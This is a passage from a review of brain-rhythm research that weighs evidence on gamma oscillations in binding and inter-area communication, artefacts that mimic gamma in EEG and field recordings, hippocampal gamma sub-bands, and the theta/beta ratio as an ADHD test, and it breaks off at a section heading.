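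Photographs are an even harder problem for the gamma hypothesis. Hermes and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the human visual cortex while people looked at flashed images. Gratings reliably produced a narrow gamma peak between 30 and 80 Hz, but faces, houses and noise patterns produced one at only a fraction of the electrodes. They concluded that people can see without narrowband gamma.

Ichim and colleagues reply that gamma could help perception without being necessary for it. They also object to how researchers usually measure it. Gamma comes in short bursts whose timing and frequency vary, so averaging over many trials can smear them into a broad rise in power with no visible peak. This objection is reasonable and testable. If it is correct, analyzing single trials should reveal bursts in response to photographs about as dependably as in response to gratings. Without such a finding,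 the averaged recordings remain evidence against the claim that gamma accompanies all binding.

The frequency also varies within a single object. Han and colleagues cite recordings by Supratim Ray and John Maunsell in which parts of V1 that responded to different places on the same object oscillated at different frequencies. Two parts oscillating at 40 Hz and 44 Hz go from perfect alignment to exact opposition in 125 milliseconds. Defenders can partly answer this objection by pointing to the short bursts, because over 50 milliseconds the same two rhythms drift apart by only a fifth of a cycle. Others have argued that the phase differences could themselves carry information about the stimulus. They may be right, but this differs from the original proposal, in which cells responding to the same object fire at the same moment.

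### Grouping without synchrony

The original cat experiments showed that synchrony can follow the continuity of a figure. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* reports that, more generally, V1 neurons tend to fire together in response to continuous shapes and to elements with similar orientations. But neighbouring neurons also receive similar input under those conditions, which could synchronise them without binding. A better test keeps the features similar and varies only how the subject groups them. Besosa and colleagues cite research in which perceptual grouping did not depend on the strength of synchrony, as we would expect if synchrony reflects the stimulus and something else does the grouping.

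Their preferred candidate is binding by rate enhancement, an account that Pieter Roelfsema developed. When someone attends to the car's shape, the neurons that represent the shape fire faster, and the increase spreads through recurrent connections to the neurons that represent its colour. The features belong together because their neurons are all more active than those representing other objects. This requires no precise timing, and it fits experiments in which attention to one feature of an object also improved processing of its other features. But a raised firing rate picks out one object from its background, so it is less clear how it could keep the features of two objects apart at the same moment. Synchrony originally appealed to researchers because it promised to do this.

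### Does the receiver respond to timing?

Synchrony can only bind or route signals if downstream neurons respond to it. There is good reason to expect that they do, because a neuron often needs several inputs to coincide before it fires. Histed and Maunsell (2014), in *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly*, tested whether synchrony affects behaviour. They trained mice to report when light had activated excitatory neurons in their cortex, and varied the timing of the light. The mice's performance depended on the total number of spikes within about 100 milliseconds. Synchronous bursts of 1 to 3 milliseconds gave no advantage over the same number of spikes spread across the whole period, even when the bursts came at gamma frequencies.

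Histed and Maunsell's experiment is probably the most quoted optogenetic evidence against a causal role for gamma, and it is easy to overstate. Besosa and colleagues at one point describe it as showing that light-driven gamma in macaque V1 raised spectral power without improving visual detection and sometimes disrupted it, but the animals were mice. The task was also very simple. A mouse that has to report whether it noticed anything can just add up spikes, while binding requires it to keep two sets of features apart. In macaques, *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation* found that weak light stimulation of V1 made a dim target harder to detect. But that experiment compared the stimulation with the effect of a visual mask, so the result provides little evidence about gamma.

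Evidence that timing matters comes from cats. In *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input*, experimenters used light to excite pyramidal neurons in the visual cortex. Two seconds of constant light produced a gamma peak near 70 Hz. They then made the light flicker randomly, with its intensity at each moment independent of what came before, and examined the light that preceded each spike. Any pattern in that light had to reflect what the cortex responded to. The spikes tended to follow light that fluctuated in the gamma range, which indicates that the circuit passes on gamma-rhythmic input better than other input.

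The two findings are compatible, because neurons near the stimulated site may respond best to gamma-rhythmic input while the areas that control a mouse's response depend only on the number of spikes. Ichim and colleagues also cite macaque research in which gamma synchronisation between V1 and V4 accompanied better transmission and faster reactions, and evidence that gamma improves the detection of touch. These experiments make it plausible that gamma helps transmit signals. They give much less support to the idea that the brain adjusts the phase of gamma to choose between signals, because preferring a frequency is different from selecting a sender by its phase.

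### Coherence as a result of communication

Under communication through coherence, the rhythms of two areas must align before the areas can communicate effectively. Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and colleagues argued in *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication based on connectivity and oscillatory power* (2021) that communication instead produces the coherence. When neurons in a sending area fire, their spikes produce synaptic currents both nearby and in the areas they project to. Field potentials mostly reflect synaptic currents, so the same spikes contribute to the recordings from both areas and make them coherent, even if the receiving area has no rhythm of its own.

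A simplified calculation shows how far this can go. Let x be the sender's signal and let the receiver's signal be y = wx + n, where w is the strength of the connection and n is the receiver's own activity, unrelated to x. The squared coherence at any frequency is then

w²Pₓ / (w²Pₓ + Pₙ)

where Pₓ and Pₙ are the powers of x and n at that frequency. Suppose w is 0.3 and Pₙ is 1 throughout, while Pₓ is 10 at the sender's gamma peak of 40 Hz and 1 at 20 Hz. The result is 0.47 at 40 Hz and 0.08 at 20 Hz. A researcher might conclude that the two areas communicate through a special gamma channel, but the connection transmits both frequencies equally well. If attention then doubles the sender's gamma power, the value rises to 0.64, even though the connection is exactly as strong as before.

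Schneider and colleagues tested their account on recordings from the frontal and parietal cortex of macaques, and from the visual thalamus and V1 of mice. Changes in oscillatory power explained prominent changes in coherence across behavioural conditions. When they used light to silence spiking in the receiving area, the coherence persisted, because incoming spikes still produced synaptic currents there. It should have disappeared if it had depended on two oscillating populations adjusting to each other. Besosa and colleagues point to similar evidence from the hippocampus.

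Schneider says in the Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) that the basic idea had come up a few years earlier, but that nobody had put it into an equation and collected the evidence. The equation provides a null model for coherence. Before researchers can conclude that coherence routes signals, they have to show that it exceeds what the sender's power and the anatomical connections would produce on their own. Most of the older evidence for communication through coherence was never tested this way.

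Attention could produce the V1–V4 result without adjusting phase. It raises the frequency of V1's gamma peak, and Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023) modelled the effect of such shifts in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*. The sender's peak frequency largely determined the size of the coherence, and a model receiver that only summed its input over time reproduced the pattern in real recordings. Laminar recordings from monkeys also fit this explanation. During an attention task, the field potentials of V1 and V4 locked together in the gamma band, but V4's spikes locked only weakly to V1's rhythm. If V4 had been oscillating in step with V1, its spikes should have followed that rhythm much more closely.

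*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* explains why comparing coherence with another measure of communication, such as how well activity in one area predicts activity in another, is less informative than it seems. In its model of V1 and V2, communication is strongest at the frequencies where coherence peaks, but both quantities are calculated from the same matrix, which records how pairs of signals vary together at each frequency. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that coherence does anything.

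A function can reliably produce a signature without depending on it. Even if coherence appears whenever two brain areas communicate, that is no reason to think that forcing them into coherence would make them communicate.

### Gamma as a sign of circuit operations

Some researchers who consider gamma important no longer claim that it performs a particular cognitive function. Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues, in *Over and above frequency* (2023), treat a gamma rhythm as a sign of which cells, pathways and operations are active in the circuit that generates it. They recommend identifying gamma rhythms by circuit instead of frequency. In the hippocampus, for example, what researchers call slow and fast gamma may reflect different input pathways. Schneider's findings do little to weaken this position, because gamma can be a sign of communication without causing it. Besosa and colleagues object that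 the position still assumes each gamma rhythm can be separated from the rest of the spectrum, which they doubt for slow gamma.

Rhythms could also have a more limited causal role. *Top-down and bottom-up interactions rely on nested brain oscillations* discusses the proposal that a sender communicates better when it shifts its activity towards the frequency that the receiver amplifies most. The cat experiment supports this at least as well as it supports communication through coherence, because it shows that the cortex has a preferred range of frequencies. On this account, coherence would increase as the signal got through, but the match in frequency would cause the better communication.

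Defenders of gamma theories can fairly raise the same doubt about imposed rhythms that applies to alpha. Ichim and colleagues note that neurons can follow an outside rhythm without any circuit that generates one. Light that makes excitatory cells fire on a schedule may bypass the exchange between excitation and inhibition that normally sets the timing. Besosa and colleagues, who criticize gamma theories, agree that artificial rhythms can force circuits into states they wouldn't enter on their own. Histed and Maunsell's result therefore can't rule out a function for natural gamma.

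Favourable results with imposed rhythms can't establish that the brain's own gamma binds features or routes signals. This limits what we can learn about gamma from attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease with lights and sounds at 40 Hz. In an early mouse experiment, an hour of flicker a day for a week cut levels of amyloid beta, a protein that accumulates in the disease, by about half. Human trials have not yet shown a notable reduction in amyloid. Even if the treatment worked in people, it would show only that 40 Hz stimulation has a useful effect on the brain.

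A better test would shift the phase of natural gamma in one area relative to another, leave firing rates and power unchanged, and check whether the receiving area starts to favour a different sender. This is very difficult because almost any intervention strong enough to shift the phase also changes firing rates. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* acknowledges that definitive causal evidence for Fries's hypothesis is still lacking. In *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain*, Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026) attribute the continuing lack of consensus to a shortage of empirical validation, particularly at the whole-brain scale.

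## Gamma-band power that did not come from a gamma rhythm

The dispute over what gamma does usually starts from a recording with raised power above 30 Hz. Ichim and colleagues warn that such power can appear when no circuit is oscillating at gamma frequencies, because eye movements, muscle tension, the spikes of nearby neurons and slow waves with sharp peaks can all produce it.

### Eye movements

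EEG researchers often found a brief, broad rise in gamma power about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Many took it as a sign that neurons were synchronising to represent the object, as binding by synchrony would predict. *Transient Induced Gamma-Band Response in EEG as a Manifestation of Miniature Saccades* (Yuval-Greenberg, Tomer and colleagues, 2008) reports simultaneous recordings of EEG and eye position, examined trial by trial. The timing of the gamma response varied between trials and followed the onset of microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements that people make while trying to hold their gaze still.

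The muscles that turn the eye produce a short electrical spike as they contract. Its power peaks around 65 Hz, according to the review *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* (Muthukumaraswamy, 2013). The timing of these spikes depends on when the picture appears. *Low-level and high-level modulations of fixational saccades* reports that microsaccades become rarer after something appears, reach a minimum at about 150 milliseconds and then rebound well above their usual rate. Averaging over many trials turns the scattered spikes of the rebound into a smooth hump of gamma power.

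Laboratories already checked for eye movements, but the electrodes they used for this mostly register the rotation of the eyeball. They are poor at detecting movements of less than a degree and hardly register the muscle spike. Yuval-Greenberg's group used a camera-based tracker accurate to about 0.01 degrees. When the reference electrode is on the tip of the nose, eye-muscle activity also shows up, misleadingly, in electrodes at the back of the head, over the visual cortex. Muthukumaraswamy describes an experiment in which changing the reference reduced or removed the "parietal" gamma response.

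The artefact can also be mistaken for an effect of thinking. Attention changes how often people make microsaccades, so two tasks can differ in gamma power because the eyes behave differently. Microsaccades are common enough for this to matter. *Combining EEG and eye tracking* reported 4,252 during steady fixation, slightly more than one per trial. In *Dissociating neuronal gamma-band activity from cranial and ocular muscle activity in EEG*, which used moving stimuli, the artefact distorted gamma power for more than 600 milliseconds. *Do Miniature Eye Movements Affect Neurofeedback Training Performance?* later found the basic effect again in people watching live feedback of their own EEG power.

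Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues limited their conclusion to the brief, broad response in scalp EEG, and accepted that other methods had shown real gamma oscillations in neurons. Scalp EEG can probably pick up some of these too. When people look at full-screen gratings, gamma power rises in a narrow range of frequencies, and *Stimulus-Induced Narrowband Gamma Oscillations are Test–Retest Reliable in Human EEG* found that this response is repeatable. Its narrow range, more than its repeatability, suggests that it comes from the brain, because eye muscles produce a much broader spectrum.

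### Muscles of the head and neck

Muscles produce electrical activity from about 20 to 300 Hz, which covers the whole gamma band. Researchers had long removed the large bursts from clenching the jaw or frowning. To find out how much muscle activity remained in recordings that looked clean, Emma Whitham and colleagues (2007) gave volunteers a drug that paralysed them completely but left them awake. The difference between the recordings before and during paralysis gives an estimate of what the muscles contribute.

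Muthukumaraswamy reports that even near the centre of the scalp, far from the larger muscles, there was about 5 times as much power at 40 Hz without paralysis as with it, and about 10 times as much at 80 Hz. If paralysis removed only muscle activity, muscle had supplied 80 percent of the power at 40 Hz and 90 percent at 80 Hz. The group began with two volunteers and eventually had six. Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, put the excess at 5 to 200 times the brain's own power between 50 and 100 Hz over much of the scalp. The volunteers had their heads on a headrest, so people sitting upright probably have more muscle activity.

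With ratios like these, slight muscle tension can look like a large effect in the brain. Suppose the brain contributes 1 unit of power at 80 Hz and muscle contributes 9. If a harder task raises muscle activity by 10 percent, total power goes from 10 to 10.9. A researcher who attributed the rise to the brain would conclude that neural gamma had nearly doubled. Mental tasks do appear to raise muscle activity. *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) tested 98 people on mental tasks, with four paralysed volunteers for comparison, and Muthukumaraswamy reports that muscle contamination increased when participants had a task to do.

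Cleaning the data afterwards only partly solves the problem. Pope and colleagues applied several standard methods to the recordings made before paralysis and compared the results with recordings made during paralysis. The better methods cleaned up the beta band, but gamma remained heavily contaminated. They got much better results with the surface Laplacian, which estimates the current emerging under each electrode from the voltage differences between that electrode and its neighbours. Over the central scalp, it removed nearly all the contamination up to 100 Hz. Near the edges, where electrodes lie over muscle, it worked well only when combined with the best cleaning method.

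Muscle contamination matters most when someone relies on the signal. Anaesthetists often paralyse patients for surgery, and a patient whose anaesthetic is too weak may then be awake but unable to show it. Halder, Juel and colleagues tested whether EEG could detect this in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (2026). They trained classifiers to distinguish normal wakefulness from sedation with paralysis in six volunteers, always testing on a person left out of the training. The classifier that used gamma power was nearly perfect. But when the classifiers were applied to recordings of the volunteers paralysed and fully awake, the gamma classifier labelled only 1 percent of the five-second segments as aware, while the alpha classifier labelled 93 percent correctly.

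With only six people, these percentages are imprecise (the confidence interval is 0 to 39 percent for gamma and 44 to 97 percent for alpha), but even 39 percent would be a poor result for gamma. The classifier had learned to detect muscle tone, which distinguishes the two training conditions as well as awareness does, and it failed on the patients who most need an awareness monitor. More testing on ordinary wakefulness and sedation would not have exposed the mistake, because muscle tone and awareness are both high in wakefulness and both low in sedation.

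### Spikes in the local field potential

Electrodes inside the brain pick up little activity from scalp muscles, but they sit close to firing neurons. A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond and, like a click, has power across a wide range of frequencies. When many neurons near the electrode fire, high-frequency power rises even if their spikes follow no rhythm.

Firing and gamma oscillations often increase together, for example when an animal pays attention, so it is hard to tell which one a recording reflects. In *Different Origins of Gamma Rhythm and High-Gamma Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex* (2011), Ray and Maunsell separated the two by changing the size of a grating. A larger grating makes neurons in the primary visual cortex fire less, because the surround inhibits them, but it strengthens their gamma rhythm. Ray and Maunsell showed two monkeys gratings of six sizes and analysed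 15 recording sites in one animal and 104 in the other.

As the gratings grew, a peak in power near 50 Hz rose, while power at higher frequencies fell along with the firing rate. In the first monkey, the switch from rising to falling power came at about 60 Hz. The second monkey had another gamma rhythm near 90 Hz, so the fall was clear only above 100 Hz. High-frequency power also followed firing from moment to moment, with a correlation above 0.85 when the grating's contrast varied slowly. The pattern held even at sites where the electrode picked up fewer than 0.5 distinguishable spikes per second, so the signal seems to come from more cells than the few that researchers can isolate.

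Spikes also contaminate lower frequencies. *Gamma Rhythms in the Brain*, a commentary on the experiment, notes measurable effects down to 50 Hz and suggests that correlations between spikes and gamma above that frequency may be inflated, especially if both come from the same electrode. In *Decoupling Action Potential Bias from Cortical Local Field Potentials*, subtracting spikes at 127 sites reduced the field potential's average power by only 4 to 8 percent, but most of that power is at slow frequencies, so the small drop is little evidence of how much spikes contribute to the upper gamma band.

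Even given Ray and Maunsell's result, high-frequency power is a good measure of how much the neurons near the electrode are firing. The mistake is to call it a rhythm and then look for a function that depends on its timing.

### The shape of slower waves

A slow rhythm with pointed waves can put power in the gamma band, just as a 10 Hz sawtooth puts power in the beta band. An 8 Hz sawtooth has extra components, called harmonics, at 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 Hz and so on, with amplitudes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 of the 8 Hz component's. A filter that passes 25 to 50 Hz keeps the harmonics at 32, 40 and 48 Hz, which together have about 13 percent of the 8 Hz component's power.

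The filtered signal looks very much like a gamma rhythm. At the sawtooth's sudden jump, the three remaining waves line up, and their combined amplitude reaches 0.62 of the 8 Hz wave's. Elsewhere in the cycle they partly cancel, and that ratio falls as low as 0.07. The result is a burst of fast waves at the same point in every slow cycle. Researchers call this pattern phase-amplitude coupling and often interpret it as a slow rhythm controlling a fast one, but this signal contains only the 8 Hz rhythm, and the filter produced the apparent fast one.

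Theta waves in the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for memory and navigation, have the kind of shape that causes this problem. In *Within-cycle instantaneous frequency profiles report oscillatory waveform dynamics* (2021), Quinn, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues recorded theta in mice and found that the average wave rises quickly and falls slowly. The shape varied a great deal between cycles and was related to how fast the mouse was moving. A filter would therefore return stronger "gamma" on some theta cycles than on others, and the strength of that "gamma" would depend on behaviour, as one might expect of a real gamma rhythm that the brain switches on and off.

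### Testing for harmonics with bicoherence

A harmonic and an independent rhythm can look the same in a power spectrum because the spectrum leaves out phase. A peak at 40 Hz could come from a theta wave's sharp edge or from a separate circuit. Bicoherence measures whether the phases of two frequencies and their sum, such as 8, 32 and 40 Hz, keep a fixed relationship over time.

Suppose we record the sawtooth twice, starting 12.5 milliseconds later the second time. In that time the 8 Hz wave advances by 36 degrees, the 32 Hz wave by 144 and the 40 Hz wave by 180. Since 36 + 144 − 180 is 0, adding the first two phases and subtracting the third gives the same result both times. This holds for any delay, because the three waves are parts of one shape. If the 40 Hz wave came from an independent circuit, its phase would drift relative to the others and the result would differ from segment to segment.

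One common form of the measure is

b² = |⟨X(f₁) X(f₂) X*(f₁ + f₂)⟩|² / (⟨|X(f₁) X(f₂)|²⟩ ⟨|X(f₁ + f₂)|²⟩)

where X(f) is the Fourier component at frequency f, with its amplitude and phase, the star reverses the sign of the phase, and the angle brackets average over segments of the recording. The value is 1 if the relationship never changes, and close to 0 if the phases are unrelated and there are many segments.

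Many laboratories instead use software that fits a smooth slope to the power spectrum and treats the peaks above it as rhythms. Besosa and colleagues point out that a better fit can't distinguish a harmonic from an independent rhythm, because the two can have identical power spectra. They make the same objection to methods that first split the recording into components. When researchers applied bicoherence to the output of one such method, they still found harmonics.

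Besosa and colleagues also object, less convincingly, that no part of a spectrum can be aperiodic, because Fourier analysis builds everything from periodic waves. But a click is not periodic, even though Fourier analysis describes it with sine waves. They themselves cite Herbert Jasper, who had helped name gamma, for his 1948 warning against the "Fourier fallacy" of treating the sine waves in a Fourier analysis as things in the brain.

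A high bicoherence value shows that the fast waves depend on theta, but it doesn't prove that they come only from the shape of the theta wave. A real gamma circuit would also produce a high value if theta restarted it at exactly the same point in each cycle, because its phase would stay fixed relative to theta. Quinn and colleagues add that the measure needs fairly long recordings and can't describe a single cycle. If true gamma bursts occurred on only a few theta cycles, harmonics from the other cycles could hide them.

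### Slow and fast gamma in the hippocampus

These questions matter most for a well-known theory about memory. CA1, an area of the hippocampus, receives input from a neighbouring area, CA3, and from the entorhinal cortex, which brings in information from the rest of the brain. Laura Colgin and colleagues proposed in 2009 that slow gamma (25 to 50 Hz) links CA1 to CA3 when an animal retrieves a memory, and that fast gamma (65 to 140 Hz) links CA1 to the entorhinal cortex when the animal encodes a new one.

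Later researchers have kept the names but changed the limits. *CA3 Synaptic Silencing Attenuates Kainic Acid-Induced Seizures and Hippocampal Network Oscillations* defines slow gamma as 30 to 45 Hz and fast gamma as 55 to 80 Hz. Ichim and colleagues attribute 30 to 50 Hz to CA3, 60 to 100 Hz to the entorhinal cortex and 100 to 150 Hz to CA1 itself. Activity at 120 Hz therefore indicates entorhinal input under Colgin's definition but local activity under theirs. Besosa and colleagues mention a component labelled "fast gamma" that peaked at 169 Hz. Changing the limits makes it easy to choose a band after seeing which one fits, though it doesn't prove that a rhythm is unreal, since alpha's peak also differs between people.

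Researchers also disagree about where slow gamma comes from. Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues traced gamma at about 30 to 50 Hz to the lateral entorhinal cortex and linked it to learning about objects. *CA2 neuronal activity controls hippocampal low gamma and ripple oscillations* implicates another area, CA2, because exciting its main cells increased low gamma in the hippocampus and inhibiting them reduced it. These results could all be correct if activity passes from one area to the next, or if several circuits produce similar frequencies. Either way, power at 40 Hz in CA1 doesn't show which input is active.

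The functions assigned to slow and fast gamma are also unsettled. Caleb Kemere and colleagues found that both increased when rats explored new places, when one would expect mainly encoding. They also found that slow gamma weakened as the rats ran faster. If CA1 needs slow gamma to receive input from CA3, running should impair retrieval, but Besosa and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.

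Silencing CA3 should be a more direct test. In *Lateralization of CA1 assemblies in the absence of CA3 input*, researchers used a toxin to block CA3's output in mice. During exploration, CA1 cells fired at 0.46 spikes per second, about the same as the 0.40 in normal mice. They still signalled the animal's location, though slightly less precisely (0.79 bits per spike against 0.87). Besosa and colleagues cite another experiment in which CA1 still had place cells, which fire at particular locations, after CA3 was completely silenced, and they conclude that slow gamma can't be how CA3 drives spatial coding in CA1.

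That conclusion follows only for the mapping of space. Colgin's proposal was about memory retrieval, and an animal with working place cells can still be unable to recall what happened at a place. To refute the proposal, a memory test would have to show that retrieval succeeds without CA3's slow gamma.

### "Spectral phrenology" and the energy cascade

Besosa and colleagues call the practice of giving each frequency band its own mental function "spectral phrenology", after the nineteenth-century attempt to read character from the shape of the skull. In their alternative, the energy cascade, large loops of neurons produce slow, strong rhythms such as theta. These loops drive smaller and faster ones, until the activity dies out at single synapses. Gamma still matters in this account as the smaller loops' response to their input, but nothing has to tune it, send it down a separate channel or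 decode it.

The theory makes three main predictions. Gamma power should rise and fall with theta power. The gamma frequency should shift continuously as input changes, without jumping between bands. And a disturbance should have effects across the spectrum instead of removing one band.

The strongest evidence is on slow gamma. In several studies, activity between 20 and 50 Hz showed significant bicoherence with theta, as harmonics would. Besosa and colleagues also analysed the firing of 1,114 cells in CA1, CA3 and the entorhinal cortex. The intervals between a cell's spikes clustered below 10 milliseconds, within bursts, and around 100 to 150 milliseconds, matching the theta rhythm. There was no cluster between 20 and 50 milliseconds, where a slow gamma rhythm should have produced one. Intervals alone are weak evidence, since a cell that fires rarely could follow a gamma rhythm and skip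 most of its cycles. But they also checked whether spikes occurred more often at a particular phase of the field potential, which would reveal a rhythm even in cells that fire rarely, and found no separate peak in the slow gamma range.

Their case against gamma as a channel between areas relies on its low coherence. Gamma coherence between CA3 and CA1 peaks at about 0.2 to 0.25, in the slow gamma band. Coherence between the entorhinal cortex and CA1 stays below 0.1 above about 60 Hz, the range in which fast gamma is supposed to carry the entorhinal signal. Theta coherence in the same circuits exceeds 0.7. In a simulation, two unconnected gamma generators reached a coherence of 0.1 to 0.25 because the same theta rhythm strengthened and weakened both. Fewer than 3 percent of CA1's principal cells locked their spikes to entorhinal gamma above 80 Hz.

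*Entorhinal Silencing Reveals Energy Cascade Organization of Hippocampal Oscillations* supports the cascade less strongly than its title suggests. Inactivating the medial entorhinal cortex cut power at 60 to 100 Hz by 71 percent in the CA1 layer where its fibres end, and by 46 and 53 percent in two other layers. Inactivating CA3 alone produced no significant change. But Colgin's theory also predicts this for fast gamma, which it attributes to the entorhinal cortex. The CA3 result came from only three animals, and the measured drops in power of 11 to 24 percent could be real.

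Besosa and colleagues put more weight on the finding that entorhinal silencing reduces power across the spectrum. This counts against a one-to-one match between pathways and bands, but it is weaker evidence for a cascade, because removing a major source of excitation would probably reduce activity at many frequencies under any theory.

### Evidence that the sub-bands are distinct

Theta's shape can explain much less of the power in fast gamma. Even in a perfect 8 Hz sawtooth, the harmonic at 80 Hz has only 1 percent of the power at 8 Hz, and real theta is smoother than a sawtooth. Spikes can also contaminate fast gamma, but that problem calls for a different control.

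Experiments also provide evidence that the circuits tend to oscillate at different frequencies. Butler, Hay and Paulsen (2018), in *Comparison of three gamma oscillations in the mouse entorhinal–hippocampal system*, made the main cells of CA3, CA1 or the medial entorhinal cortex sensitive to light, then varied the light smoothly at theta frequency, so it had no sharp edges that could supply the fast frequencies. Driving CA3 produced slower gamma than driving CA1, both in living mice and in brain slices. Besosa and colleagues reply that gamma's frequency also depends on how strongly a circuit is driven, so the ranges of two circuits could overlap in a behaving animal. Butler's experiment shows that the circuits can differ, but not whether they stay different enough for frequency to identify them.

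Ichim and colleagues add that the three gammas in CA1 peak at different phases of theta. This suggests that they are separate rhythms, but theta's harmonics, which come from the shape of its wave, also peak at a fixed phase. Distinguishing slow gamma from those harmonics therefore requires a further test, such as bicoherence.

An older lesion experiment is harder to explain with harmonics. After researchers removed the entorhinal cortex on both sides, gamma at 40 to 100 Hz disappeared from part of the hippocampus, and strong rhythmic activity at 25 to 50 Hz appeared in CA3 and CA1. Theta fell by 50 to 70 percent, and a harmonic of theta should have weakened with it. Besosa and colleagues interpret the new activity as a pathological, seizure-like state in which CA3 has lost its normal inhibition. They may be right about the injured brain, but the result still shows that CA3's circuitry can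 produce a rhythm in the slow gamma range without strong theta. Researchers still dispute whether it does so in a healthy animal.

The best evidence for separate functions comes from Fernández-Ruiz's group. They used light to impose a 53 Hz rhythm on inhibitory cells in the entorhinal cortex, which weakened particular gamma sub-bands in the layers that receive its input. The animals had trouble learning about either places or objects, depending on which part of the entorhinal cortex was disrupted. A functional label needs this kind of selective effect, but the stimulation also disrupted the firing of excitatory cells throughout the targeted region. Disrupting a region that handles objects should impair learning about objects whatever frequency the region uses. To attribute the deficit to gamma, an experimenter would have to show that animals still learn when the firing is disturbed equally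 but its gamma timing is left intact.

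## The theta/beta ratio as a test for ADHD

Clinicians have used the theta/beta ratio to help decide whether a child has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which affects about 5 to 7 percent of children. The ratio is the EEG's power in the theta band divided by its power in the beta band, usually measured at the top of the head while the child sits with open eyes. Doctors otherwise diagnose ADHD from interviews, questionnaires and behaviour, so a measurement from a machine was appealing.

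### From slow waves to a diagnostic ratio

In 1938, Herbert Jasper and two colleagues described slow activity of 5 to 6 waves a second over the front and centre of the head in children with behaviour problems. Later groups found more theta in children with ADHD, and some also found less beta. Theta rises when people are tired or drowsy, and researchers linked low beta to poor concentration, so the two findings suggested that the cortex in ADHD is slowed or under-aroused. Joel Lubar combined theta and beta into the ratio in 1991. *EEG spectral analysis of attention in ADHD* describes how practitioners also tried to "normalize" the slowing by training children to change their own theta and beta.

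The first large study seemed to confirm that the ratio could identify individual patients. In 1999, Vincent Monastra and colleagues tested 482 people with a single electrode and a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations. They reported that the test identified 86 percent of the people with ADHD (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98 percent of those without it (its specificity).

### The device and its trial

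In July 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2013) authorised an EEG device called NEBA for patients aged 6 to 17. Clinicians may use it only after completing their own evaluation, to support either a diagnosis or a decision to test further. According to the authorisation letter, the device is "NOT to be used as a stand-alone". Carlat (2014), in *The New FDA Approved EEG Test for ADHD*, put the cost to patients at up to $425 for a 20-minute procedure.

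The FDA's summary of the evidence, available in Innolitics' *NEBA SYSTEM*, describes a careful trial of 275 young people who had come to 13 US clinics with attention or behaviour problems. A clinician diagnosed each patient, and separate staff recorded the EEG. A panel of three specialists then agreed on a best-estimate diagnosis without seeing the EEG result or the clinician's conclusion.

The device combined the ratio with the clinician's opinion. If the clinician had diagnosed ADHD, a high ratio counted as support for the diagnosis and a lower one as a reason to look for other conditions. If the clinician had ruled out ADHD, the ratio couldn't change that decision.

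The panel decided that 145 of the 275 patients had a main problem other than ADHD, but the clinicians had diagnosed 93 of those 145 with ADHD. The device flagged 85 of the 93 to be checked for another condition. It also wrongly flagged 21 of the 116 patients whom the clinicians had correctly diagnosed with ADHD. *Integration of an EEG biomarker with a clinician's ADHD evaluation* reports that accuracy improved from 61 to 88 percent.

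This is the best evidence for the ratio, because the trial compared people with ADHD to people with conditions that doctors confuse with it, not to healthy people. But the clinicians' initial accuracy was low, which left a lot of room for improvement. The ratio also separated the groups much better than it had in most other recent studies, even those that compared children with ADHD to healthy children. Among patients whom the clinicians had diagnosed with ADHD, it was high in 82 percent of those diagnosed correctly and only 9 percent of those misdiagnosed.

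### A difference that shrank

*A Decade of EEG Theta/Beta Ratio Research in ADHD* (Arns, Conners and Kraemer, 2012) combined nine studies of 1,253 children and adolescents with ADHD and 517 without. The effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average theta/beta ratios divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 0.75 for ages 6 to 13 and 0.62 for ages 6 to 18. But the results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, and Arns and colleagues considered both effect sizes to be overestimates.

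The six largest studies that reported the ratio itself show how the results changed:

| Year | Participants | Average ratio, ADHD | Average ratio, controls | Share of ADHD group with a high ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 368 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 86% |
| 2001 | 97 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 2008 | 159 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 87% |
| 2010 | 336 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 38% |
| 2012 | 100 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 26% |
| 2012 | 435 | 9.8 | 8.5 | not given |

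In the younger age group, the correlation between a study's effect size and its year of publication was −0.97. The gap between the ADHD and control groups closed mainly because the ratio rose in the controls. Sampling error can't explain this, because the 1999 study had 64 controls with a standard deviation of 0.8, so their average is uncertain by only about 0.1. Something about the children, the recordings or the analysis must have changed.

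Arns and colleagues suggest that healthy children now sleep less, which would raise their theta. That may contribute, but one of the studies they cite found that children slept only about 30 minutes less in 2005 than in 1985, which seems too little to double the ratio in about a decade. They consider differences in equipment unlikely to explain the trend. One research group, using the same methods throughout, found a high ratio in 80 percent of its ADHD patients in 2001 and in 35 percent in 2011. The early studies may also have overstated how well the test worked. Some, including the 2008 study, compared patients with norms recorded between 1979 and 1987. If healthy children's ratios have risen since then, more of today's children will look abnormal against those norms.

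Monastra and Arns later worked with van Dijk, deBeus and others on *Different Spectral Analysis Methods for the Theta/Beta Ratio Calculate Different Ratios* (2020), which analysed the same recordings in five ways. The methods gave different ratios, but none of them distinguished children with ADHD from controls.

Arns and colleagues concluded that the ratio isn't a reliable diagnostic measure. But they estimated that 25 to 40 percent of patients have a raised ratio, and proposed using it to predict who will respond to stimulants or to EEG training. The diagnostic studies neither support nor refute this predictive use.

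### From a group difference to an error rate

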